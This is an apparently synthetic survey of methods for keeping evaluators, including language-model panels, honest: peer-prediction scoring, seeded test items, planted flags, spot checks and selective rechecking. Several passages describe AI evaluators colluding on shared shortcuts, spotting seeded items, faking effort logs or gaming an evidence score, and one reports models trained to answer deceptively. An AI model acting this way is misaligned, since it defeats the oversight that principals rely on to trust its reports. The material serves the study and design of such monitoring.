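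Suppose half of all software changes are longer than 200 lines, length has nothing to do with faults, and idle reviewers call the long changes faulty. Two idle reviewers always agree on the same change but agree only half the time on unrelated changes. Their average score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than three times the 0.146 that careful reviewers get. Even if only 10% of changes were long, idle reviewers would score 0.18. The rule rewards reviewers for agreeing more often on the same change than on unrelated ones, and in both cases the shared shortcut produces a larger difference than careful but imperfect checking does.

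Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every rule that uses only the members' reports and doesn't require the principal to know how their signals are distributed. No such rule can guarantee that honest checking rewards every member at least as much as every other equilibrium does, because the rule can't distinguish the signal the principal wants from any other signal that members share. A later summary of the work, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), extends the argument to cues somewhat related to quality.

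The proof shows that a more profitable shortcut can exist, but it doesn't show that members will find it. Honest checking is still an equilibrium in the software example, because a reviewer who judged by the length of a change while their partner checked carefully would score 0. Gao and colleagues report that people answered honestly in some experiments but colluded on uninformative answers in another. Students in a large class might struggle to agree on which feature to use, although *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* suggests that combining several features could lead them to similar grades. Language models may not need to coordinate, since even models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

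### Subtracting what the cue predicts

One response is to reward only agreement beyond what the easy cue would produce. The principal also obtains the cue, for example by asking a language model for a quick label on every item, and applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule separately to the items with each label. If idle reviewers call every long change faulty, they agree as often across unrelated long changes as on the same one, so they score 0 within that group, and likewise among the short changes. Careful reviewers still average 0.146, because length is unrelated to faults.

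*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses this approach for crowd workers who may submit a language model's answers as their own. It measures how strongly workers' answers are related after accounting for labels the principal generated with a model. A worker who copies those labels adds no information to them, so should earn nothing.

If the cue carries some information about quality, scoring changes separately by cue also reduces careful reviewers' reward. Suppose a quick label flags half of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. Under the original rule, idle reviewers who copied the label would score 0.241. If the principal scores flagged and unflagged changes separately, copiers score 0 and careful reviewers average 0.128 instead of 0.146. The principal then rewards reviewers for what checking adds to an answer it could have produced itself with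 little effort. This doesn't contradict the proof by Gao and colleagues, because the principal now knows something about the cue.

The correction has to be accurate, however. Suppose idle reviewers share a cue that splits the items in half, and the principal's version of the cue matches theirs on 90% of items. Within each of the principal's groups, the idle reviewers still agree on every shared item, but they match on only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of unrelated ones. Their score is therefore 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, which is still higher than that of careful reviewers. A principal that uses one model to imitate another's shortcuts may therefore leave enough shared behaviour to reward idleness.

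### Adding some trusted answers

The other option is to compare some reports with answers from a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. A simple scheme pays evaluators for agreeing with the trusted answer when there is one and a flat fee otherwise. A mixed scheme replaces the flat fee with peer prediction. Gao and colleagues prove that the simple scheme needs fewer trusted answers to make checking the best choice, whatever the others do, than the mixed scheme needs to make honest checking the most profitable equilibrium. Their proof covers all the existing peer-prediction rules they consider that fit their framework.

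The earlier example, in which reviewers can score 0.5 against each other by following the length of a change, shows why. Suppose trusted answers are always right, the principal uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to score reviewers' agreement with them, and the payment scale is 20 times the cost of a check. A careful reviewer then averages 0.162 against a trusted answer, while one who follows length averages 0.

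- In the simple scheme, only the trusted comparisons reward anything. Checking pays if the principal has trusted answers for at least 31% of the items.
- In the mixed scheme, the shortcut still earns 0.5 on every item without a trusted answer. Checking becomes more profitable than the shared shortcut only if at least 78% of the items have one.

If the payment scale rises to 100 times the cost, the simple scheme needs trusted answers for only 6% of the items, but the mixed scheme still needs them for 71%. Higher payments hardly help the mixed scheme because they also raise the profit from the shortcut.

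Dasgupta and Ghosh reached a very different conclusion. They dismissed random checks by the principal as too wasteful at the scale required, and proved that even a small chance of having a trusted colleague on each item makes careful work essentially the only equilibrium of their own rule. The disagreement depends on whether members share a cue they can follow without checking the item. A rare trusted colleague is enough to stop members from agreeing without doing the work if checking is their only way to learn about an item, but when they can all follow an easy cue, they lose little from an occasional comparison with that colleague. A principal confident that its evaluators share no such shortcut could do without trusted answers, but it would need some evidence of this if the evaluators were language models.

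Gao and colleagues also describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others that needs fewer trusted answers because it arranges students in layers. The teacher checks the top layer, and each lower layer is rewarded for agreeing with the one above. If the top students have enough reason to work, so do the students compared with them, and so on down. Honest work is then the only equilibrium, but every student must know which layer they are in. Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown used the simple scheme for peer grading in a large class, and according to Gao and colleagues, it worked well over three years.

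### Peer prediction between language models

Peer prediction can also score long written answers, where two reports never match word for word. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, measure how much one model's answer helps a third model predict another's. For each question, their algorithm goes through every pair of answers:

1. One answer is the source and the other is the target. A separate language model, called the expert, calculates the probability of the target's text from the question alone.
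2. The expert reads the source and calculates the probability again.
3. The source's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. If reading the source raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.05, for example, the score is ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.01, the score is −0.69.

The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict other answers, including wrong ones, because someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will make mistakes. Qiu and colleagues show that answering honestly is an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff if everyone has the same beliefs about how the answers are related. If beliefs vary, honesty is still close to an equilibrium when there are enough experts and participants.

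For their training experiment, they first taught Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to give deceptive answers. They then ranked answers by peer prediction and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one, without an answer key. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 covering mathematics, science, law and other subjects. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, the training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also did better than training on quality ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

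Peer prediction often works best with a weak expert. When a deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of an ordinary judge, the judge's ratings were worse than chance at identifying honest answers. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it and a deceptive one misleads it. The source makes little difference to a capable expert, which can work out much of the target's answer itself.

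The results depend a lot on the choice of expert. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model above the deceptive version on 78.5% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44.3%, worse than chance. In a separate test, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. A principal would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose an expert. The method also worked better in mathematics and physics than in the humanities. With one of the experts, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the four participants were deceptive.

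These experiments test honesty and the quality of answers, not effort. The models faced no penalty for thinking longer, and the deceptive ones were following instructions or earlier training rather than trying to save work. In theory the score should reward effort that makes an answer more informative, but these results don't show whether it would keep a model checking when checking is penalized. Most of the models also date from 2024.

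This kind of score could also reward reviewers who don't check. Suppose an expert expects reviewers to be careful, with 10% of changes faulty and an accuracy of 0.95. Before reading the source reviewer's verdict, it gives a probability of 0.86 that the other reviewer will say "fine", and after reading "fine" it raises this to 0.945. Two reviewers who always say "fine" therefore score 0.094 every time, while careful ones average 0.132. Their score falls to 0 only if the expert learns that they say "fine" about everything. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule avoids this problem by using the reviewers' actual answers on other items.

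### What counts as payment for a model?

The economic theory assumes a worker who wants money, but a score can affect a language model in other ways, such as serving as a reward in training, as in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues. The principal then pays no money, so large scales, negative scores and the profits that Azrieli's experts make have no direct cost. Whether the model learns to check depends on how the average gain from checking compares with any penalty for tokens or time, and on whether training can detect that gain among noisy scores.

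Training also may not reach the most profitable equilibrium. Suppose two models train together under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with 10% of items faulty, an accuracy of 0.95 and a scale of 20 times the penalty for a check. A model gains by checking more often only if its partner already checks at least 34% of the items, since 20 × 0.146 × 0.34 is about 1. If both start below that level and have no shared cue, training moves both towards never checking. A principal could avoid this by starting with models that usually check, or by comparing each model with a partner whose behaviour is fixed.

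The principal can also use scores to select models, keeping those that score well and dropping the rest. This can find a model that already checks carefully, even if rewards wouldn't change how any of the models behave. But if the score favours a shared shortcut, selection will keep the models that use it.

If a contractor runs the evaluators, it receives the payment and can respond by choosing a better model or allowing more reasoning, even if the model has no information about the payment. The contractor may also control several members of the panel and can make their verdicts match without checking anything. The principal should therefore compare each verdict with one from a different contractor, and preferably from a different model, since two contractors may use the same one.

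A principal can also state the payment in the prompt. In Malenfant's game, some models responded closely to rewards stated this way, while others checked at a loss or stopped checking for reasons that are hard to predict. A promised bonus for surprising agreement is harder to reason about than the fees in that game, because its value depends on what another evaluator does with the same item.

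## How often must the evaluators themselves be checked?

A principal that has some answers it trusts can reward evaluators for being right rather than for agreeing with one another. The number of answers it needs depends mainly on how common faults are. If nearly all the work is sound, an evaluator that approves everything is nearly always right, so comparing a random sample of its verdicts with the truth reveals little about whether it checked. If the principal plants items with known answers, it can learn far more from each comparison, provided that evaluators can't pick those items out.

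### The verifier's dilemma

Suppose a reviewer earns a reward *R* for each fault it finds and pays *c* for each check. It has to show where the fault is, so it can't collect the reward by calling everything faulty. If a share *π* of items are faulty and a check always finds the fault, each check earns *πR* on average. The reviewer therefore checks only while *π* is at least *c*/*R*. If the reward is 50 times the cost of a check, this minimum share is 2%. If a check finds only 95% of faults, the minimum rises to 2.1%.

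The floor causes trouble when checking deters bad work. Developers who expect a careful review take more care, so faults become rarer. Once fewer than 2% of changes are faulty, reviewers stop checking, and developers have less reason to be careful. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, call this the verifier's dilemma, a name they trace to a 2015 paper on blockchains. (A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers with no central authority, so the participants have to verify each other's entries.)

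For example, suppose a developer saves $5 by working carelessly, which always produces a fault, and pays a $50 fine if a reviewer finds it. The developer gains from carelessness only if reviewers check fewer than 10% of changes. Suppose also that reviewers gain from checking only if more than 2% of changes are faulty. The two sides might settle where reviewers check 10% of changes at random and 2% are faulty, because neither then gains by changing its behaviour. Doubling the fine halves the checking to 5% but leaves faults at 2%, because the fine doesn't affect what reviewers gain from checking. Doubling the reviewers' reward for finding a fault halves the faults to 1%.

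Zhao and colleagues describe a similar outcome in opML, a system for verifying machine-learning computations on a blockchain. In equilibrium, providers cheat with some constant probability and verifiers check with some constant probability. They also prove that no payment rule can make it an equilibrium for everyone to always be honest, if verifiers report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking has a cost. If providers never cheat, a verifier who checks always reports "success", so one who reports "success" without checking receives the same payment and saves the cost.

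The fault rate can also fall below the floor for reasons unrelated to checking. If better coding models reduce the share of faulty changes from 10% to 1%, the reward for finding a fault has to rise from 10 to 100 times the cost of a check.

### Random comparisons and seeded items

The principal can pay *B* for each right verdict on items whose answers it knows, instead of paying for faults. The evaluator doesn't know which items these are. In the earlier case, 10% of changes are faulty and a careful evaluator is right 95% of the time.

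- **Random comparison.** The principal obtains trusted answers for a random 10% of the changes. An evaluator who always says "fine" is right on 90% of them, so checking gains 0.05*B* per compared item and 0.1 × 0.05*B* = 0.005*B* per item overall. To cover the cost of a check, *B* must be at least 200*c*.
- **Seeded items.** The principal makes 10% of the items seeded, half of them faulty and half sound. An evaluator who always says "fine" is right on only 50% of these, so checking gains 0.1 × 0.45*B* = 0.045*B* per item. *B* need only be about 22*c*.

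At these rates, the principal pays a careful evaluator an average of 19*c* per item with random comparison and 2.1*c* with seeded items. With seeding, however, evaluators carry out about 11% more checks for the same number of real changes.

Most of the difference in average pay comes from rewarding evaluators equally for recognising faulty changes and sound ones. If the principal pays nine times as much for recognising a faulty change, an evaluator earns the same by always saying "fine" as by always saying "faulty", and nearly twice as much by checking. Random comparison then also needs an average payment of only 2.1*c*. The table gives the payment for each right verdict on a known item, again with 10% of items compared or seeded.

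| Method | 10% of real items faulty | 1% of real items faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random comparison, equal payments | 200*c* | No payment is enough |
| Random comparison, more for faults | 12*c* if sound, 111*c* if faulty | 11*c* if sound, 1,111*c* if faulty |
| Seeded items, half faulty | 22*c* | 22*c* |

Equal payments fail completely in the last column because always saying "fine" is right 99% of the time, more often than a careful evaluator. Unequal payments still work on average, but pay then depends on very few items. If 1% of 1,000 changes are faulty and the principal compares 100 of them, there is a 35% chance that none of the 100 is faulty. A hundred seeded items would include 50 faulty ones.

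The same arithmetic shows how often evaluators need testing when payments are capped. Suppose the principal can pay at most 100*c* for a right verdict and 10% of changes are faulty. Under equal payments, it has to compare a random 20% of the changes with trusted answers, but it needs to seed only 2.2% of the items. Each trusted answer can serve the whole panel, so adding members increases the total payment but not the number of answers the principal has to obtain.

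### Keeping seeded items hidden

Some of the planted items have to be sound. If all of them were faulty, an evaluator could get every one right by calling everything faulty, and would also reject every real change. The planted faults should also vary, because an evaluator that learns they are always security holes can run a security scanner and ignore everything else.

Seeded items also have to look like real work. An evaluator that recognises every seeded item at a glance can check those and guess on the rest, however much it is paid. If it recognises half of the seeded items in the example, the other half make up only 5.3% of the items it doesn't recognise as seeded, and the payment has to rise from 22*c* to 42*c*. If it recognises nine out of ten, the payment has to be about 202*c*, and seeding no longer has an advantage over random comparison.

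Software companies can take realistic items from their own history. The version of a program that reached customers with a fault and the version that fixed it provide one faulty and one sound item that look much alike. If the code is public, however, the fix may have been in a language model's training data. Artificial faults avoid that problem, but the script that inserts them may leave a recognisable pattern, like the one that optimisation exploited in Malenfant's game.

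The principal can look for such patterns by giving a model a shuffled mix of real and seeded items and asking it to sort them. If it does better than chance, evaluators could too. A poor result is weaker evidence that evaluators can't tell the items apart, because a model may respond to a clue that it doesn't mention when asked.

Seeded items become less effective with use, because the contractor that runs the evaluators can keep every item and look for repeats. If a principal has 500 seeded items and uses a different 100 each week, the contractor will have seen them all after five weeks. It can then find them with a simple search and run a careful model only on those.

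Airports use a version of this method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The screener and the screening company must both treat each image as real until the system shows that it was planted. A software principal must also make sure that a planted fault that gets approved never reaches customers.

### Planting flags in machine-learning jobs

Two of the most detailed designs for planted items come from work on verifying computations. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, consider a contractor who trains a model in many stages, while several verifiers each repeat a few stages chosen at random. Training uses the data in a random order, but a computer generates that order from a starting number. Anyone who repeats a stage with the same starting number should get the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences.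 The design uses this to hide "flags" in the job:

1. The contractor trains most stages with a normal starting number and a secret selection of stages, the flags, with one of two alternatives. All of these are valid ways to train, so the flags do the model no harm.
2. Before verification, the contractor submits a sealed record of which stages are flags.
3. A verifier repeats a stage with the normal starting number. If the result doesn't match, it tries one of the alternatives and then reports "normal", "flag 1" or "flag 2".
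4. The verifiers' reports settle what each stage was. A verifier earns a reward for each flag it identifies and pays a fine for a wrong report.

With only one type of flag, a verifier could report "flag" whenever the normal number failed, without finding out whether the contractor had cheated. With two types, a verifier who guesses the type is wrong half the time, and the fine for a wrong guess is larger than the reward for a right one.

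Without flags, Zhao and colleagues derive the same kind of floor as before, where a verifier does best to be lazy if the rate of cheating is below the cost of repeating a stage divided by the extra reward for finding a cheat. Flags give verifiers a reason to check even if nobody cheats. In the paper's tests, 20% of stages were flags. At that rate, its conditions require a reward of more than 11 times the cost of repeating a stage. A verifier then earns at least 2.2 times that cost per stage on average and spends about 1.2 times that cost, including the second attempt on flags. The guarantee holds as long as at most about 3% of contractors cheat. Above that rate, the proof doesn't rule out that honest verifiers lose too much in fines.

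Few stages need repeating. The tests used jobs of 1,000 stages that paid twice what they cost. Suppose trusted verifiers repeat ten stages, and the contractor loses the whole payment if any of those stages is wrong. Skipping a single stage saves a thousandth of the job's cost but brings a 1% chance of losing the payment, which is twice the job's cost. Skipping a tenth of the stages leaves the contractor only a 35% chance of getting paid. So in this case, repeating 1% of the work is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

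Panels can't copy the last part of this design, because a careful evaluator makes mistakes and an honestly repeated computation doesn't. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.95 has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten verdicts, so a principal who withheld the whole fee for one error would often punish careful work. The tests used image classifiers trained under several kinds of simulated cheating, so they also don't show how people or language models respond to flags. Attacks that corrupted every stage always failed, but cheating on only some stages sometimes succeeded.

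A company that plants its own items knows the right answers, but on a blockchain there may be nobody whom everyone trusts to judge the verifiers. *It Takes Two* therefore combines flags with peer prediction and uses linear programming to choose the scores. Because the designer knows how often flags occur, the scores can make checking profitable for a verifier whose colleagues also check, and make every kind of guessing unprofitable.

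Suppose 20% of stages are flags of a single type, verifiers never misread a stage, and a check costs 1. One set of scores that satisfies the paper's conditions awards 2 for any match, deducts 13 from a verifier that reports "normal" when its colleague reports a flag, and deducts 1.75 for the reverse. If its colleague checks, a verifier earns 1 after costs by checking too, and loses 1 on average by always reporting "normal" or always reporting "flag". But if both always report "normal" without checking, each earns 2. Peer prediction with flags is therefore still vulnerable to evaluators that share a default answer, so a principal who knows which items are seeded should score reports on those items against the known answers.

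The paper also shows that honest behaviour remains worthwhile if a small enough share of verifiers collude or report maliciously. It assumes that verifiers never mistake honest work for cheating, which is reasonable for an exact computation but not for a review of someone's code. Later work has stayed close to these origins. According to Zhao and colleagues, Cao and others extended the flag design to real blockchains and added job scheduling so that contractors don't waste energy competing for jobs.

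### Monitoring people who judge preferences

Developers train many chatbots on the judgements of people who read two replies and say which is better. These judgements often have no right answer, since two careful people may disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, ask how many judgements a company must inspect to tell whether an annotator is working carefully. In their model, an annotator carefully judges a share *η* of the items and picks at random on the rest.

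The usual method is to have an expert judge some of the same items. Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest error that any such test could have on four collections of preference data. For three of them, experts would have to inspect about 100 to 500 items per annotator to reduce the error to a reasonable level, even if the test could use the exact probability that people would prefer each reply. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its items had a clear favourite. If an annotator judges 1,000 items a week, experts might have to inspect several hundred of them. The experts could then do the annotation themselves, but someone would have to monitor them too.

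Another way to check annotators is to show them some items twice and count how often their two answers match. Suppose that people prefer the first reply 70% of the time on every item. A careful annotator then agrees with a careful expert on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items, while one who tosses a coin agrees on 50%. If careful annotators repeat their own earlier answer 90% of the time, the gap is much wider, because a coin-tosser still does so only 50% of the time. For the difference to equal two standard errors, the comparison with an expert takes about 156 items, and the self-consistency check takes only about six. Liu and colleagues find that self-consistency works better than comparison with an expert over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when most items are close calls.

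The result depends heavily on the assumption that idle annotators answer at random. An annotator who always chooses the longer reply would be consistent without reading either one. A language model may give the same answer to the same prompt every time, whether or not it evaluated the item carefully, and a contractor can save the first answer and reuse it. Repeated items are therefore much better at catching people who click at random than at catching evaluators with a habit. A few seeded pairs in which the shorter reply is clearly better would expose the habit of choosing the longer one.

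Liu and colleagues also study how to turn the results into pay. Because monitoring is imperfect, the company earns less than it could if it saw quality directly. If pay rises in proportion to measured quality, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of monitored items. No other contract makes it shrink faster. With a single bonus for passing a threshold, it shrinks only as 1/√(*n* log *n*). Going from 100 to 1,000 monitored items would remove roughly 90% of the shortfall under proportional pay and 74% under the bonus. However, earlier work found that a bonus does better if annotators can choose only between a few fixed levels of care.

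### Auditing when errors are rare

Rare errors make evaluators hard to measure as well as hard to motivate. An evaluator that gets 1% of its verdicts wrong makes one error per 100 comparisons on average. Finding no errors in 100 comparisons is weak evidence that an evaluator never errs, since one that is wrong 3% of the time would also make none about 5% of the time.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studies a related quantity, calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the items where it reports 90% confidence. A principal would want to know whether an evaluator is well calibrated before giving its confident verdicts more weight. Wang argues that detecting a calibration gap about as large as the model's error rate *ε* requires at least roughly 1/*ε* labelled items, or about 20 items at an error rate of 5% and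 100 at 1%, ignoring constant factors.

Measuring the average gap takes more labels than detecting that it exists. By Wang's formula, the error of the best possible estimate from *m* randomly chosen labels is proportional to (*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3), where *L* limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence rises. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test, the error is proportional to √(*ε*/*m*), so halving it takes only four times as many.

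Wang also proves that without any labels, the worst-case error stays large however many outputs the auditor collects. Two models can give identical answers with identical confidence levels when only one is calibrated on the true labels, so an auditor who sees only the outputs can't tell them apart. An auditor who already knows something about the model may do better than this worst case.

The paper is a preprint by a single independent author, and some of its data look wrong. One table gives a model a 100% error rate on WinoGrande, a two-choice test on which guessing would be right half the time. The experiments therefore add little support. The basic limit for rare errors is easier to trust because it follows from counting. A sample with no errors can't show how an evaluator behaves when it makes one.

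The principal needs faulty items to measure how often an evaluator misses faults, and the formula doesn't give the number of labels this takes. If 1% of changes are faulty, finding 50 faulty ones takes trusted answers for about 5,000 random changes, whereas a seeded set of 100 items can include 50 planted faults. The seeded result applies to real work only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones.

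### Can a model supply the trusted answers?

Trusted answers usually require an expert's time, so a principal might want a strong model to provide them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, work out how much this can save when the aim is to measure another model's accuracy. The standard method has three steps:

1. The judge model scores the other model's answers on a large set of items.
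2. The principal obtains trusted answers for a small random sample and measures how far the judge's scores are off on average.
3. It corrects the judge's average on the large set by that amount, giving the judge less influence if its scores track the trusted ones poorly.

How much a judge can reduce the number of trusted answers needed depends on the correlation *ρ* between its scores and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge scores, each trusted answer provides at most as much information as 1/(1 − *ρ*²) trusted answers would without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge scores answers no more accurately than the model being judged produces them. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of trusted answers needed.

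The saving is often smaller. Suppose an evaluator and a judge are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items and err independently. By this formula, 100 trusted answers plus unlimited judge scores give about as precise an estimate of the evaluator's accuracy as 164 trusted answers alone. If half of each model's mistakes fall on the same items, the figure drops to 125, because the judge approves half of the evaluator's wrong answers. Real models' errors are strongly correlated, so the lower figure may be closer to what a principal should expect.

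The experiments used models released up to 2024, but the theorem depends on relative ability, so newer models don't make it obsolete. A better judge helps a principal whose evaluators are older or cheaper models. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the evaluator, the limit rises from 2 to 20. In the example, a judge with an accuracy of 99% would make 100 trusted answers as useful as about 970. In the paper's main tests, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge reported probabilities instead of a single answer, savings also slightly exceeded two with Llama 3.1 405B judging the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. A principal who already uses the strongest available models as evaluators has no better model to judge them, so the limit of 2 still applies.

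The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the original task. For example, a test suite can show that a program fails even if the program was hard to write. The theorem also assumes that the principal chooses items uniformly at random. Sampling different types of item separately can do somewhat better, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely saved more than a factor of two when the evaluated models were among the strongest.

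A principal could use a judge's answers to set payments as well as to measure accuracy. Suppose again that 10% of changes are faulty, and that a judge with an accuracy of 0.9 labels every change. If the judge's and evaluator's errors are independent, a careful evaluator matches the judge 86% of the time and one who always says "fine" matches it 82%. The principal can now compare every verdict instead of one in ten, so a payment of 25*c* per match is enough to make checking better for the evaluator than always saying "fine". But an evaluator who can run the same judge can copy its answers and match it 100% of the time.

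## Can effort be made visible, and where should a fixed checking budget go?

Spot checks and seeded items test whether evaluators are right. A principal can also look for traces of the checking itself, which are available even for items with no known answer. A contractor can show fairly easily that it used computing power, but showing that a model examined the item is much harder. A principal that runs its own models can see most of their effort, so its main problem is how to spend a limited budget.

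### Evidence that an evaluator checked

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six resources to record when comparing groups of models with single models: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and calls to outside tools. A principal could ask a contractor for the same figures. They measure how much the contractor spent, but most of that spending could have had nothing to do with the item. Other evidence has a closer connection to the item, but an idle evaluator can fake that too:

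| Evidence | How an idle evaluator could fake it |
|---|---|
| Token count or bill | Pad the reasoning with irrelevant text, or report tokens it never generated |
| Log of opened files | Open every file and ignore the contents, or invent the log |
| Tests run | Run only tests that are sure to pass |
| Written reasons | Write something plausible from the title and the first few lines |
| A fault with a test that reproduces it | Submit a test that fails for an unrelated reason, or a trivial fault from a cheap scanner |

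If the files and tests are on the principal's own machines, a contractor can't invent the log, though the contractor's model can still ignore the files it opens. Even a large token budget is weak evidence of effort. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that the visible reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 models stopped well short of the budget they had requested. Extra tokens may also do little to improve accuracy. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), doubling the token limit on questions about accounting and law took 1.72 times as long and changed accuracy by 0.21%. The higher limit corrected 130 answers but made 103 others wrong.

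A principal with access to the same model could repeat a sample of the contractor's reviews, as verifiers do with stages of a training job. Large differences might show that the contractor used a cheaper model or left out a file. But a model can receive a file without using it, so the principal can also replace the file with a blank one and run the review again. If the verdict and the reasons stay the same, the model probably didn't use the file.

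A reproducible fault is the most convincing evidence of effort, partly because it is easier to judge than a whole piece of work. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one model judge both research-level mathematical proofs and specific errors that a model claimed to have found in them. The model ranked a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one 68% of the time for whole proofs and 90% of the time for proposed errors. However, a careful reviewer of a sound item has no fault to show, so its approval looks the same as an idle reviewer's.

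### When evaluators optimise the evidence

A reviewer that approves a change could give reasons the principal can test. For example, it might claim that a new line prevents a crash when a user submits an empty form. The principal can delete the line, submit an empty form and see whether the program crashes.

In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) stress-tested a score of this kind. In their experiments, a language model designs programs that make predictions from data, and explains its choices. It might claim that an applicant's savings help predict whether a loan will go bad. To test this claim, the researchers remove the savings data, retrain the program and measure how far its accuracy falls. The basic score is the average fall over all the claims, with any rise in accuracy counted as zero.

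Averaging gives the model a reason to make fewer claims. Suppose it makes eight claims, and testing four of them lowers accuracy by two percentage points each, while testing the other four makes no difference. The average is one point. Leaving out the other four would double the score without improving the program, and a single safe claim would score as well as the four good ones.

The model did not discover this trick unprompted. Lee and colleagues raised the weight on the score until it far outweighed the usual differences in accuracy, but the number of claims did not fall significantly on any of the six tasks. When a prompt explained the averaging and told the model to make fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute the negative result largely to their set-up, because the model's feedback never mentioned the number of claims and the model made at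 most 38 proposals per run. They also found that the score had barely influenced the search in their original system. A principal should therefore measure how much an effort score affects decisions before concluding that evaluators can't game it.

The second weakness appeared when the model could query the measure before committing to its claims. Before submitting each program, it could run up to four tests of the effect of removing a piece of data. On four of the six tasks, it then made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed. Most of these changes were no larger than the differences between identical runs, but on a credit-scoring task the share that passed rose from 40% to 50%. On new data from the same task, the score for the model's reasons fell from 0.034 to 0.016, so the reasons may have explained the program less well even though a larger share of claims passed. Part of the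 fall may come from a cap on the scores of small programs, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

A principal can prevent the first problem by choosing the claims itself. It might pick ten lines of a change at random and ask every reviewer what would break without them, so that saying less can't raise the average. Scoring the total instead of the average would let reviewers add empty claims at no risk. The principal can prevent the second problem by collecting the answers before anyone has access to the scoring tests, and scoring them on inputs the reviewers haven't seen. A reviewer could still explain the ten lines correctly and miss a fault elsewhere, so some of the reward should depend on whether the evidence improves the decision, as it did for lookups under CREDIT.

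### Which verdicts deserve a second look?

Suppose a principal can carefully recheck only about a quarter of its panel's verdicts. The natural choice is to recheck the closest votes. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 judge each case separately, and GPT-6 Astra settles only their disagreements, so it never reviews a mistake that all three make.

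Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate when this choice is right. Nine members vote on a yes-or-no question. In 90% of cases they err independently, each with probability 20%. In the other 10% they share misleading evidence, and each is wrong with probability either 80% or 90%. A second check replaces the majority's answer with a verifier's answer, which is wrong 2% of the time.

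The table shows how often the final answer is wrong. Each column compares the policies at the same checking rate, 26% of cases in the first column and 24% in the second. "Close votes" are 5–4 or 6–3 splits.

| Second checks go to | Members 80% wrong when misled | Members 90% wrong when misled |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Random cases | 9.06% | 9.41% |
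| Votes where a check helps most | 7.93% | 6.73% |

Checking close votes beats random checking in the first column but does worse in the second. The reason becomes clear from how often the majority is wrong at each split, which follows from the paper's formulas:

| Members' error rate when misled | 5–4 | 6–3 | 7–2 | 8–1 | 9–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.0% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
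| 90% | 20.8% | 4.2% | 6.0% | 12.5% | 24.3% |

When members are 90% likely to be misled, all nine give the same wrong answer in 39% of the misleading cases. All nine are right in only 13% of ordinary cases. A unanimous vote is wrong more often than a 5–4 vote, so the best policy is to check unanimous votes first. The policy of checking close votes uses about two-thirds of its checks on 6–3 votes, which are the most reliable of all.

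The second check also has to avoid the evidence that misled the panel. If members are wrong 80% of the time when misled and the verifier is always wrong in those cases, checking everything gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking nothing. Checking only the 5–4 votes then has the lowest error rate of the policies Krishnamaneni and Kurni tried, at 10.39%.

These calculations use artificial votes, but real panels also make unanimous mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did. Discussion can make unanimity less reliable. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer exam questions. After three rounds of debate, they were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered separately.

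A principal can find out which situation it is in by checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts. In a sample of 50, it would expect about 5 errors in the first situation and 12 in the second. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) uses random checks in an algorithm that sends every uncertain case to a trusted check, along with a random share of the cases it confidently accepted or rejected. The algorithm uses the results to adjust its thresholds, with separate targets for wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

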